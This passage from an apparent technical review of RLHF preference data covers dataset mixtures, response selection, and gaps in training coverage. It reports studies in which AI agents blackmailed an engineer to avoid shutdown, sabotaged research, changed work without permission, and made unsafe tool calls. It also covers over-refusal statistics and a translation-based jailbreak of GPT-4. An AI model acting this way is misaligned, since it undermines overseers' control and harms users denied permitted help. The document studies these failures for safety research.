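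The figures are tiny for a rare kind of request. Suppose one PKU-SafeRLHF pair in a hundred concerns a medicine overdose, and no other source covers the subject. There would then be about 269 such pairs, or 0.03% of the mixture. If training used batches of 128 pairs, one would appear about every 23 batches. If the model went from 73% to 50% on all of them, the average loss would rise by about 0.0001, too little to notice on a training curve.

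A small share can still give a good result, because sources often agree and a large network can learn from several at once. Ye and colleagues' reward model chose correctly on 91% of the safety comparisons in RewardBench, a public test for reward models, though its training also included extra terms to discourage shortcuts such as judging by length. Like the training loss, this figure is an average, so it could hide failures on overdoses.

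The shares also depend on how many pairs each instruction produces. *Tulu 3* reports about 64,000 distinct instructions in UltraFeedback, so the RLHFlow mixture has roughly five pairs for each. UltraFeedback's share of the loss is 43% partly because its creators collected four responses to each instruction, which can form six pairs.

Ouyang and colleagues met a related problem because their labellers' rankings varied in length. The longest rankings produced six times as many pairs as the shortest, so a plain average over pairs would give some instructions six times the weight of others. The reward model also overfitted in a single pass through the data when they shuffled all the pairs together, because each response appeared in several pairs. They solved both problems by keeping all the pairs for an instruction in the same training step and dividing their loss by the number of pairs, which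 gave each instruction equal weight.

### More instructions or more responses

A team that can pay for judgements of 48,000 responses could collect two responses to each of 24,000 instructions, or four responses to each of 12,000. In *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, Song, Yu and colleagues (2024) compared these options. They started from HH-RLHF, the conversations that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, and used two other language models to add responses until each instruction had four. A public reward model then ranked all the responses, and a different one scored the trained models.

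OPT-1.3B and LLaMA-7B were each trained in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning used only the top-ranked response, while preference ranking optimization (PRO) trained the policy directly on the whole ranking. The table gives the average reward-model scores.

| Model and method | 24,000 instructions, 2 responses | 16,000 instructions, 3 responses | 12,000 instructions, 4 responses |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
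| OPT-1.3B, PRO | 53.78 | 54.67 | 55.30 |
| OPT-1.3B, supervised | 52.63 | 54.18 | 55.06 |
| LLaMA-7B, PRO | 55.16 | 55.89 | 57.50 |
| LLaMA-7B, supervised | 54.63 | 55.53 | 56.13 |

With the larger budget, more responses per instruction gave better results every time. With one eighth of that budget, four responses still beat two in all four settings, but three did not always beat two. Song and colleagues conclude that adding responses helps more than adding instructions.

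Song and colleagues give the two sets equal budgets by counting one annotation per response, but a ranking of four responses contains six comparisons. The 12,000 longer rankings therefore hold 72,000 comparisons, against 24,000 in the set with more instructions. Ranking four responses would also take a person longer than choosing the better response in each of two pairs. The supervised results point to another cause of the gain, since the supervised method ignores the comparisons and imitates only the top-ranked response. The best of four responses is usually better than the best of two, so the longer rankings supplied better examples to copy.

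All the instructions also came from one dataset, so adding more of them may have brought little that was new. Song and colleagues suspected as much and proposed a measure of instruction diversity,

$$d = r_{\text{unique}} \times m^{p},$$

where $m$ is the number of instructions, $r_{\text{unique}}$ is the share of two-word sequences left after removing repeats, and $p$ is a constant that they set to 0.5. Doubling the number of instructions then multiplies diversity by at most 1.41 if the share of unique sequences does not rise. Across datasets of 1,500 to 36,000 instructions, the models' scores followed a straight line in $d$ much more closely than in $m$.

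The measure was less useful as a guide to collecting data. Song and colleagues began with 6,000 instructions and added 6,000 more, chosen for their low overlap in wording with existing ones. This raised the score by 0.07 to 0.87 points in five of six settings, compared with adding instructions at random, and lowered it by 0.44 points in the sixth. The measure compares wording, so a thousand requests for recipes with unusual ingredients would look diverse even though they are all the same kind of task.

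*Tulu 3* reports what seems to be the opposite result. Its developers trained an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and tested it on public benchmarks. For most of their data, they sampled responses to each instruction from four models, and GPT-4o rated each response for helpfulness, instruction-following, honesty and truthfulness. They used the response with the highest average rating as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. Performance improved on several benchmarks as they increased the number of distinct instructions. But when they kept UltraFeedback's 64,000 instructions and increased the number of pairs from 64,000 to 180,000 and then 383,000 using the existing responses, average performance stayed about the same. Scores on reading comprehension, school mathematics and open-ended chat fell slightly.

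Song and colleagues added new responses, whereas the Tülu 3 team formed more pairs from the same four. Under the Bradley-Terry model, four responses have only three independent gaps in score, and the other three gaps follow by addition. Forming all six pairs can average out some noise in the judgements, but it doesn't show the model any new behaviour. Tülu 3's benchmarks also covered many kinds of task, so there was more to gain from new instructions than in a test on HH-RLHF alone. Neither study shows how a developer with human labellers should use a fixed amount of labelling time across a wide range of requests.

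Tülu 3 also compared 100,000 instructions already used in supervised fine-tuning with unused instructions from the same sources. The unused instructions gave slightly better results, and combining the two kinds seemed to work best. Across different mixtures of sources, the listed averages ranged only from 60.5 to 62.3. Many mixtures differed by a few tenths of a point, about as much as the supervised 8-billion-parameter model's average changed with the random seed. These results are therefore weak evidence for ranking individual sources, and the finding about re-paired responses is more useful.

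Later work has used the Tülu 3 data as a starting point. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) found only about 6,000 repeated instructions in it and had 264,806 pairs left after removing them, so the dataset has close to one pair per instruction. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) compared it with a curated mixture of 190,000 pairs on two models that had the same supervised training. On the Llama model, the smaller mixture raised the score on TruthfulQA from 56.8 to 63.3 and on a set of hard reasoning tasks from 40.5 to 45.0, while the score on a test of checkable constraints rose from 80.4 to 81.1. The Qwen model also improved on all three. Three other versions of the new mixture did little or no better than Tülu 3's data on most of these tests, which suggests that the gain depended on careful selection. The comparison does not separate the effect of better instructions from that of better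 responses, but it shows that a developer can remove much of the data without losing quality.

### Selecting instructions for the policy

The policy's instructions need no preference labels, but adding more of them does not always improve the model. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025) at ByteDance added five million instructions to their original million. The new instructions came mostly from open sources and covered mathematics, programming, creative writing and other tasks. With all six million, a model of about 25 billion parameters did no better than with the original million. Its test scores peaked after about 3,500 training steps and then declined.

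The team found an explanation in the rewards. A generative reward model, meaning a language model trained to judge responses, compared each answer with a reference. The reference was a known solution for reasoning tasks and the best of several responses from the supervised model for other tasks. A score of 0.5 meant that the two were equally good. Responses to about 90% of the new instructions scored above 0.5, but when the team read them, they found that many were worse than the reference and had scored well because of patterns that the reward model happened to reward. The problem was most severe in the responses with the highest scores.

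Shen and colleagues therefore kept only the 10% of new instructions with the lowest scores, about 500,000, and added them to the original million. They call this method Pre-PPO. They first normalised the scores within each subject, because subjects with generally lower scores would otherwise have filled the selection. They also changed the order of training, starting with programming alone, where unit tests provide a reward that is hard to cheat, then gradually adding mathematics, and finally using the full mixture.

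On the team's own tests, the two changes together raised the smaller model's overall score from 37.7 to 38.8, and that of a larger model, with about 150 billion parameters, from 49.7 to 50.8. On a harder version of the tests, the smaller model gained 1.2 points and the larger one gained 1.4, of which selection accounted for 1.1. Human evaluators scored the larger model at 67.6, compared with 64.4 for the baseline, a statistically significant difference ($p = 0.01$). Among the separate skills they judged, only science and mathematics showed a statistically significant gain.

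Keeping 20% or 50% of the new instructions gave worse results than keeping 10%. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign that good instructions are scarce, but another explanation fits the experiment equally well. A low score can mean that an instruction is difficult, or only that the policy has not yet learned to exploit the reward model on it. In the second case, a better reward model would make many of the discarded instructions useful again. The team's other results give this explanation some support. Test scores kept rising throughout training on tasks with automatic checks, but began to fall after about 2,100 steps on tasks with no known solution. Restoring some of the discarded mathematics and logic instructions also helped slightly.

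### Matching the traffic or over-sampling

If a dataset contains each type of request in the same proportion as user traffic, its average loss reflects the average request. This suits qualities that matter in nearly every answer, such as clarity and a sensible length, and mistakes do the least damage on the most common requests. The traffic data must be recent, since a mixture that matched last year's users may not match this year's.

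A random sample of instructions can miss rare requests. InstructGPT's reward-model dataset had 33,000 instructions, and a random sample of that size has a 72% chance of missing a type of request that makes up one in 100,000. Yet a service with ten million requests a day would receive about a hundred requests of that type daily. If they concern overdoses or threats of violence, a developer needs to make sure the dataset includes them.

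A simplified calculation shows how far to over-sample. Let $q_k$ be the share of traffic of kind $k$, $h_k$ the harm from an error and $n_k$ the number of labelled pairs. Assume that the error rate falls in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n_k}$, and that pairs of one kind teach nothing about another. The expected harm is then proportional to

$$\sum_k \frac{q_k h_k}{\sqrt{n_k}}.$$

With a fixed total number of pairs, harm is lowest when moving one pair from any kind to another would make no difference. That requires $q_k h_k / n_k^{3/2}$ to be equal for every kind, so

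$$n_k \propto (q_k h_k)^{2/3}.$$

A kind of request that makes up 1% of the traffic should get about 4.5% of the preference pairs even when its errors are no worse than others, because the first examples of any kind of request reduce errors the most. If its errors do a hundred times as much harm, it should get half of the pairs. Errors on all other requests then become about 41% more frequent, because only half as many pairs cover them.

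What a model learns from some real requests carries over to others, which reduces the need to over-sample. But the lessons also conflict, as Bai and colleagues found when their early assistant kept recommending therapy. A dataset that over-samples dangerous requests should therefore also include harmless ones that resemble them, such as a question about the safe dose of a medicine, so that the model does not learn to refuse the whole subject.

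Copying existing pairs is the cheapest way to over-sample, but the least effective. Repeating each PKU-SafeRLHF pair thirteen times would give that source about the same weight as UltraFeedback, but the reward model would train on the same 26,874 pairs and could memorise them. New instructions from specialists add coverage but cost much more. A developer can also collect extra pairs for a rare kind of request, then reduce their weight in the loss to match that request's share of traffic. This gives the reward model more varied examples without overrepresenting rare requests in the loss, but errors on those requests also count only in proportion to that share.

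## What happens when a kind of instruction is missing

If a preference dataset has no requests of a certain kind, nothing in it shows the reward model which responses to them are better. Suppose the reward model therefore gives every response to such a request the same score. Equal scores cancel in the exact solution of the RLHF objective, which leaves

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x).$$

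The policy keeps the reference model's behaviour, good or bad. If the reference model responds harmfully in 22% of cases, the trained model will too. A small difference in score would change this. With $\beta = 0.1$, scoring the harmless responses 0.33 higher would lower the rate to 1%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of 0.33 means that judges pick the harmless response only 58% of the time. But the reward model can't learn even this small gap, because it has no pairs for this kind of instruction.

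In practice the scores are rarely equal, because a reward model applies what it learned from other requests. Those scores can be worse than equal ones, as happened on dangerous requests when Bai and colleagues trained a reward model only on helpfulness.

### Claude 4 and tool use

In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which models worked as agents, meaning that they carried out tasks by calling tools such as an email account. The scenarios were fictional and gave the model an unethical way to reach its goal. Models from several companies took it, including Claude 4, and some blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe Anthropic's search for the cause. They considered three explanations:

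1. The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally rewarded such behaviour.
2. The behaviour had spread from other parts of training, such as those that build capabilities.
3. The safety training had a gap, so the model fell back on what it had learned in pretraining.

They now think the gap in the training data was largely responsible. The vast majority of the data used to train Claude 4 to be helpful, honest and harmless was chat-based RLHF data with no agentic tool use. That had been enough while people mainly used the models for chat.

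Some of the evidence concerns pretraining. In a scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Kutasov and colleagues think the model treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and continued it as science fiction about AI often does. To test this, they trained a base model on 14 million tokens of new stories about well-behaved AIs, then gave it generic chat training. This model misbehaved significantly less often than one with the same chat training and no stories, even though the stories were not about blackmail or similar temptations. Training on a larger collection that combined stories with documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave) reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

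They also ran reinforcement learning on four versions of a smaller model, using environments that target harmlessness. The versions with better earlier training kept their advantage, and even the baseline version improved. This is good evidence against the idea that harmlessness training was rewarding the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues say the result also counts against other parts of training as the cause. That is harder to accept, because these runs left out the environments that build capabilities and so could not have shown whether one of those was responsible. The stories don't identify the cause either, since a treatment can work without reversing it.

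In a more direct test of the gap, Kutasov and colleagues modified a set of chat environments in which users make harmful requests, usually with a short system prompt or none. They added tool definitions and wrote longer, more varied system prompts, but left the users' messages unchanged. The tools were never useful for the request, and the model was always talking to a person. Adding these environments to the mix produced what they call a "small but significant improvement" in how quickly the model got better on the agentic tests. They changed the tools and the system prompts together, so the gain may not come from the tools. The result does show that a model can learn different things about agentic work from two datasets with the same user requests.

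### Filling the gap

Kutasov and colleagues tried the obvious fix, which was to train on scenarios like those in the tests. They had Claude generate tens of thousands of such scenarios and kept about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant did nothing unethical. The table shows Claude Sonnet 4's average misalignment rate on three tests (blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime) after training on different datasets.

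| Training data | Tokens | Misalignment rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| No additional training | – | 22% |
| Similar scenarios, good behaviour only | 30 million | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with better reasoning in the responses | about 29 million | about 3% |
| The same method with more data | about 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users facing ethical dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

The first set of transcripts closely matched the test and all showed the right behaviour, yet training on them cut the rate of misbehaviour by only a third. To get better responses, the team sampled new ones using a system prompt that encouraged transparency and respect for rules, then removed that prompt before training. The assistant declined to misbehave in both sets, but in the first it often just ignored the opportunity, while in the second it was more likely to discuss why it declined.

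A language model prompted to look for misbehaviour had selected the first set of transcripts. The results were even worse when the team selected transcripts by their score from the preference model, Anthropic's name for the reward model used in RLHF. Kutasov and colleagues believe that the preference model, like Claude itself, was poorly calibrated about good behaviour in these situations. If so, adding agentic instructions only to the optimisation stage would not have solved the problem, because the reward model used to train the policy on them would have had the same gap. Developers in this position also need new comparisons or some other source of reward.

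The most surprising result is that the advice dataset, which consists entirely of chat, did as well as 28 times as much data made to resemble the tests. In one example, a security architect for a power grid asks whether automated defences should be allowed to affect more of the network without human approval. Claude declines to name a threshold, suggests automatic action only for low-impact steps that are easy to reverse, and recommends involving the people responsible for operations. The user faces the dilemma in these chats, whereas in the tests the model faces it and must act.

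If the model had only lacked practice with tools, more chat data should not have helped so much. The earlier data may also have lacked problems in which someone can reach a reasonable goal by breaking a rule or avoiding oversight. A developer who checked the dataset only for tool use would have missed this.

New instructions alone were not enough, though. In the last step of making the advice dataset, Claude rewrote each response to fit the constitution more closely. Without that step, the dataset lowered the misalignment rate only from 22% to 19%.

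These are Anthropic's results on its own models, and outsiders can't repeat them without the training data and the preference model. Most of the experiments used supervised fine-tuning, which was quicker to run. Kutasov and colleagues write that the same prompts had similar effects in reinforcement learning with suitable rewards, but the percentages in the table come from training models to imitate good responses, so they aren't estimates of what preference pairs would achieve.

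### Do other agents show the same gap?

In *Natural Emergent Misalignment*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), also at Anthropic, applied RLHF with chat-like prompts to a model that had learned misaligned behaviour elsewhere in training. The model then behaved well on chat-like tests but remained misaligned on agentic tasks. The competing explanations in Kutasov and colleagues' work can therefore both be true of one model. Other training can cause the behaviour, and a gap in the RLHF data can leave it in place.

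*Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026), a study from outside Anthropic, tested five open models on 384 harmful requests, first in chat and then with tools for finance, healthcare, education or legal work. A program checked each tool call for forbidden actions, such as requesting protected data or skipping a required approval. The study then measured how often a request that a model had refused in chat led to an unsafe call once the model had tools.

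| Model | Refused in chat | Unsafe call after refusing in chat |
|---|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |

Qwen and Llama refused almost equally often in chat but behaved very differently with tools. Command R's figure is low because it called a tool on only 11% of the harmful requests, but every one of those calls was unsafe. Compared with a neutral prompt, explicit safety reminders in the system prompt lowered the rate for all five models, to 3% for Gemma but only to 39% for Qwen.

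The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so some of the difference may come from the wording rather than the setting. The gap seems smaller for larger commercial models. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found that in five of six models, fewer than 10% of interactions combined a safe text response with an unsafe action. GPT-5.2 was the exception, at 21% with a neutral prompt and 28% with one that encouraged tool use.

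These studies support Anthropic's finding that good behaviour in chat is an unreliable guide to what a model does with tools. They can't confirm the cause, because nobody outside the developers knows how much agentic preference data most of these models were trained on.

### Languages

Most preference data, including InstructGPT's, is in English. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT could still sometimes follow instructions in other languages, so some of what it had learned about following instructions did not depend on the language. However, it often answered these instructions in English.

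Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024) tested this kind of transfer in *Reuse Your Rewards*. They trained a reward model on preferences in one language and used it to train policies in another. In summarisation and open-ended dialogue, human judges preferred the resulting models to unaligned ones in up to about 70% of comparisons. The standards for an accurate summary or a relevant reply are much the same in German as in English, and a model that handles both languages well can apply them to both.

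Safety has transferred less reliably. In *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (2023), Yong, Menghini and Bach translated harmful English requests into languages with little text online. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to fewer than 1% of the requests in English, but for 79% of the requests it gave a harmful answer in at least one of these languages. Its answers were much safer in widely used languages. Newer models may do far better. We also can't tell from this result how much of the failure came from missing preference data, because languages that lack it usually lack pretraining data too. A model that processes a language poorly may fail to detect harmful requests in it.

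Translating English pairs is the cheapest way to add a missing language. But the translations keep the English speakers' subjects and ideas of politeness, so requests about local law or customs will still be missing.

### Harmless requests that resemble harmful ones

Suppose every request in the data that contains the word "kill" is dangerous, and judges always prefer the refusal. A reward model that scores refusals higher whenever the word appears will fit these pairs perfectly. It will also score a refusal higher when someone asks how to kill an enemy in a video game. Developers call this over-refusal, and it happens here because the data contains no harmless requests with the word "kill".

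*C-Instrument* (Zhang, 2026) addresses this problem in a safety classifier with 4 billion parameters, which labels requests safe or unsafe. The original classifier blocked "How do I kill someone in Call of Duty?" and 22.4% of the harmless requests in XSTest, a public test of paired safe and unsafe requests that share a suspicious word. Zhang wrote a policy for each harmful topic, such as fraud or privacy, and made a grid by crossing the topics with different ways of asking. For each boundary in the policies, a language model wrote a safe and an unsafe request with similar wording, such as "Explain what a phishing email looks like" (safe) and "Help me craft a convincing phishing email" (unsafe). Reinforcement learning then rewarded the classifier for correct labels.

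To decide where to add examples, Zhang tested the classifier on unseen requests from each cell of the grid at several checkpoints. If $r_c^k$ is the share of correct labels in cell $c$ at checkpoint $k$, and $\bar r^k$ is the average over all cells, the cell's score is

$$s_c = 1 - \frac{\sum_k (r_c^k - \bar r^k)^2}{\sum_k (1 - \bar r^k)^2}.$$

A cell whose accuracy improves along with the average gets a score near 1. If average accuracy rises from 0.90 to 0.95 and then 0.98 while one cell stays at 0.80, that cell scores about −4, which indicates that training is having no effect on it. In Zhang's data, a cell about public and private information scored −11.9, and the next worst scored −0.33. However, a cell with perfect accuracy at every checkpoint scores 0, lower than a cell that is average throughout, so the score is better for finding stuck cells than mastered ones.

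Zhang had already added 187 examples to the privacy topic without looking at what the classifier was getting wrong, and accuracy did not change. Zhang then added examples aimed at the observed mistakes, such as questions about personal details of fictional characters, and accuracy rose from 73.3% to 80%. This is only weak evidence for targeted additions, because it concerns one topic and Zhang does not say how many targeted examples were added.

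The full training had a cost that XSTest almost concealed. The table shows error rates before and after.

| Test | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---:|---:|
| XSTest | 22.4% → 12.8% | 2.5% → 3.0% |
| WildGuardTest, plain requests | 11.4% → 4.3% | 12.8% → 15.5% |
| WildGuardTest, disguised requests | 10.8% → 6.2% | 26.7% → 32.8% |
| ToxicChat, real user traffic | 5.9% → 4.2% | 14.4% → 21.0% |

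On every test, the classifier blocked fewer harmless requests but missed more harmful ones. It had mostly become more permissive and was not much better at telling the two apart. Whether this is an improvement depends on how common harmful requests are and how serious the harm is. If 1% of requests are harmful, the ToxicChat rates imply about 25 fewer wrongly blocked requests for each additional harmful one that gets through. That might be a good trade if the harmful requests are for rude jokes, but a terrible one if they involve weapons.

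Zhang also reports two additions that failed. One proposed policy change reversed 4 of 60 labels that were already settled. Adding sexual content as a new topic improved accuracy on that topic's examples but lowered balanced accuracy over the whole grid from 94.4% to 91.6%, with the largest losses on privacy and discrimination, so a developer who measured only the new topic would have kept it. All of these results come from one researcher and a small classifier trained on known labels, so they suggest what can go wrong in preference data for a chat model, but not how often.

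Agents can also over-refuse by not calling tools at all. The AgentAlign training set is meant to prevent this. According to *Beyond Task Completion* (2026), it combines refusals of harmful requests with examples of harmless ones that need several tool calls. Its creators reported little loss of usefulness. However, *The Cold-Start Safety Gap in LLM Agents* (2026) found that on harder tasks that need an exact series of tool calls, training on AgentAlign lowered a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model's score from 64% to 17%. The harmless examples apparently did not include tasks this difficult. *AgentBoundary* (2026) tested agents on 2,787 groups of related tasks and found that none consistently completed authorised work while also blocking hidden harm.

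### When alignment carries over

Advice in chat changed how Claude behaved with tools, but ordinary chat RLHF had not. Kutasov and colleagues think the advice worked because it taught ethical reasoning along with the right answers. A model can apply reasons to situations that look nothing like the examples it learned from, but if it learns from examples alone, it may only learn what to do in similar ones.

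De la Fuente and Conmy (2026), in *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, tested a simple version of this idea. They fine-tuned a small model on mathematics problems with boxed final answers, then asked it for gift advice, facts and technical instructions. It boxed only 10.3% of these answers. When each training response began with the sentence "I always put my final answer in \boxed{}", the figure rose to 94.5%, which fits Anthropic's explanation. But when they replaced that sentence with "This is one question from a larger set of problems", which gives no reason to box answers, the model still boxed 62.5%. Other irrelevant sentences gave between 21.5% and 62.5%, and de la Fuente and Conmy have no explanation for this.

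Stating the reason worked best, but much of the transfer occurred without it. Any control for Anthropic's result would therefore need text of similar length and style without the ethical reasoning. The rewriting experiment comes closest to such a control, but its two sets of responses may also have differed in other ways.

Refusals can also carry over to tool use when the training data is very small and doesn't explain them. In *Before Retrieval Begins*, Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) fine-tuned seven small open models on 80 harmful requests with plain refusals and 80 harmless requests with ordinary answers. None of the examples involved a tool. They then gave each model a tool for fetching web pages and new harmful requests that included a link. Three models called the tool less often on these requests, by 20, 55 and 62 percentage points, and still used it on at least 95% of harmless ones.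 The results for the other four were less clear: one used the tool on only 81% of harmless requests, two stopped using it on harmless requests, and one produced repeated fragments of tool calls. They trained each model only once, so chance may explain some of these differences, but refusals learned from the same data don't always transfer equally well across models.

Shen (2026), in *Shortcuts and Boundaries*, found strong transfer between kinds of agentic work. The training tasks set resource limits that a model could exceed to get more done, and one version of the model lost reward whenever it exceeded them. This version finished without a violation 89.1% of the time on 32 unfamiliar tasks in which the rules about evidence and approval changed along the way, compared with 53.1% for a version rewarded only for the work. Both versions completed all the work. The reward came from automatic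 checks, so this is not a test of RLHF, but it suggests that a model can learn something as general as staying within its permissions from one family of tasks.

In all these experiments, transfer depended on the model treating the old and new requests as the same problem. A shared reason or type of rule seems to help, while a consistent difference in format, such as tools that never appear in training, lets the model tell them apart. This is only a rough guide, because no study here offers a measure that developers could calculate from the data to predict which missing requests the model will handle well.

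Later training can also undo the transfer. De la Fuente and Conmy found that further fine-tuning on harmless, unrelated data could erase an aligned behaviour while leaving the model's abilities intact. However, *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which 84% of the gains from safety training in agentic settings survived later training for helpfulness.

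### How training on the test hides the gap

A test can reveal that a kind of request is missing from training only as long as its scenarios represent others the developer hasn't thought of. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios like those in its agentic tests, and the model's blackmail rate fell to nearly zero. According to Kutasov and colleagues, it still misbehaved in situations far from that training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which did not have this training. In their own experiments, training on similar scenarios also reduced misbehavior on the tests but did not reduce misalignment in a separate automated audit. Because such training can leave a problem in place while making the test unable to detect it, developers hold out some checks that they never use for training.

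Publishing test scenarios can have the same effect. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reran published blackmail and espionage scenarios on four recent models and found no harmful actions in 48 runs. The paper suggests that the scenarios have been public for long enough that developers' training now covers them. The models may instead have improved more generally, which would also explain the result. One of the four was Claude Haiku 4.5, the only other production model that Anthropic trained on such scenarios.

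Tests on new scenarios are more informative, but their results differ. For *AM-Bench*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 35 scenarios set in seven industries and ran each 25 times on ten models. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which Anthropic did not train on the test-like scenarios, almost never misbehaved. This is the best outside evidence that the later repairs worked beyond Anthropic's own tests. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) gave Sonnet 4.6 a simulated research project that raised concerns about AI welfare. It blocked or changed the work without permission in 11 of 20 runs, though it told the team each time. Claude Opus 4.7 interfered without permission in 2 of 20 runs.

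Lynch and colleagues had searched for scenarios that would produce failures, so the rate of 11 in 20 is weak evidence of how often Sonnet 4.6 would do this in ordinary use. They found the scenario partly by testing variations on Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 0% on the original agentic tests but intervened without permission in 8 of 20 runs of this scenario.

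## Choosing the responses to compare

For each instruction, a developer decides which models write the responses, how many to collect, how good they should be and how much the two responses in a pair should differ in quality. These decisions matter even if every judgement is correct, because a preference pair carries information only about the difference between its two responses.

### UltraFeedback's pool of models

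UltraFeedback, the largest source in the RLHFlow mixture, takes its responses from a varied pool of models. According to a summary by Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, the pool included commercial models, Llama models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, and models from other families. Each instruction has four responses, for a total of about 256,000. *UltraFeedback* (2023), by Cui, Yuan and colleagues, reports over a million pieces of GPT-4 feedback on these responses. When GPT-4 rated separate qualities, it saw all four responses at once, which was meant to keep its standard consistent.

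Responses from one model tend to share its knowledge, style and mistakes, so drawing on several models gives judges more varied responses to compare. Later projects have used more models. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), for example, uses 30 from 12 families, ranging from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. However, many of these responses are unlike anything the policy would write.

Collecting more responses per instruction raises the quality of the best one, but by less each time. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of two responses is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, the best of four 1.03, the best of eight 1.42 and the best of sixteen 1.77. Each doubling doubles the work of writing and scoring. The gain depends on how much the responses vary. If a second source has the same average quality but half the spread, its best of eight is on average 0.71 of the first source's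 standard deviations above the mean, which is worse than the first source's best of four.

### Why near-identical responses teach little

If two responses differ by 0.1 in Bradley-Terry score, judges will pick the better one 52.5% of the time. If the reward model starts by scoring them equally, each label pushes the gap between their scores by 0.5 in one direction or the other. These pushes nearly cancel, leaving an average of 0.025 toward the better response, and it would take about 1,600 labels for this average to be two standard errors above zero. With a score difference of 2, judges pick the better response 88% of the time, and a handful of labels is enough.

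Another reason DPO learns little from such pairs is that it raises the log-probability of the chosen response while lowering that of the rejected one. Each log-probability is a sum over tokens, so if two responses begin with the same words, the updates for those words cancel exactly. If the responses are identical, there is no update.

Two responses with similar wording can still make a useful pair if they differ in quality. "Take one tablet" and "take ten tablets" differ by a word or two, so a preference between them trains the model specifically on the dose. The model learns little from pairs in which the two responses are about equally good.

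Very easy pairs have a different weakness. Once the reward model scores the chosen response 6 points above the rejected one, the pair has almost no further effect on training, because the slope of the loss is about 0.002, compared with 0.27 for a gap of 1.

### The case for good chosen responses

Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, argue that the quality of the chosen response matters much more than that of the rejected one. For one instruction, let $\pi_w(y)$ be the share of pairs in which $y$ is the chosen response and $\pi_l(y)$ the share in which it is the rejected one. They assume that the two responses in a pair are independent draws from these distributions, and work out which policy minimises the DPO loss. Their proof uses calculus, but counting leads to the same answer:

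1. Take any two responses, $a$ and $b$. Pairs with $a$ chosen over $b$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(a)\,\pi_l(b)$, and pairs with $b$ chosen over $a$ occur with frequency $\pi_w(b)\,\pi_l(a)$.
2. The odds in favour of $a$ are the first frequency divided by the second.
3. The loss is lowest when the predicted odds, $e^{r(a)-r(b)}$, equal the odds in the data. This happens when $r(y) = \log\big(\pi_w(y)/\pi_l(y)\big)$, up to a constant.
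4. Putting this reward into the exact solution of the RLHF objective gives

$$\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

If the rejected responses come from the reference model and $\beta = 1$, then $\pi_l$ cancels $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and the best policy is exactly $\pi_w$, so the model learns to write what the judges chose. Replacing bad rejected responses with much worse ones changes $\pi_l$ mainly for responses that judges almost never choose. For those responses, $\pi_w/\pi_l$ was already close to zero, so the policy hardly changes.

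Pan and colleagues infer that we can't reasonably expect a model to write much better responses than the chosen ones. Their formula supports this less well at the low values of $\beta$ that developers normally use. Suppose the reference model writes an excellent response half the time and a mediocre one otherwise, and the excellent one makes up 60% of the chosen responses. If the rejected responses again come from the reference model, the trained policy writes the excellent response 60% of the time when $\beta = 1$, but 98% of the time when $\beta = 0.1$. At $\beta = 0.1$, its responses are therefore better on average than the chosen ones, though it still writes only responses that were in the data.

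Pan and colleagues trained the supervised version of Tülu 3 8B on 41,633 instructions from UltraFeedback. They gathered five responses to each instruction, ranked them with a public reward model and built datasets from different ranks. The table shows scores on TruthfulQA and on AlpacaEval 2, which compares conversational responses and corrects for length.

| Chosen / rejected | AlpacaEval 2 | TruthfulQA |
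|---|---:|---:|
| No preference training | 12.7 | 46.8 |
| Low / worst | 25.8 | 56.1 |
| Medium / worst | 26.7 | 58.0 |
| High / worst | 30.9 | 61.3 |
| Best / worst | 36.5 | 62.2 |
| Best / low | 34.5 | 58.6 |
| Best / medium | 34.2 | 59.4 |
| Best / high | 33.6 | 58.7 |

Improving the chosen response from low to best raised the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, while changing the rejected response from high to worst raised it by only 2.9. But a better chosen response also widens the gap to the worst one, so the upper half of the table doesn't separate the effect of the chosen response's quality from the effect of the gap.

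A second experiment separates the effect of the chosen responses' quality from that of the gap more cleanly. When Pan and colleagues held the gap roughly constant and used better chosen responses, the AlpacaEval score rose by 8.7 points where the gap was large and 7.1 where it was small. When they kept the chosen responses identical and widened the gap by changing the rejected ones, the score rose by only 1.4 points in one comparison and 0.8 in the other. This is good evidence for their claim about conversation. Scores on school mathematics varied much less, staying between 78.0 and 81.3 across all these datasets.

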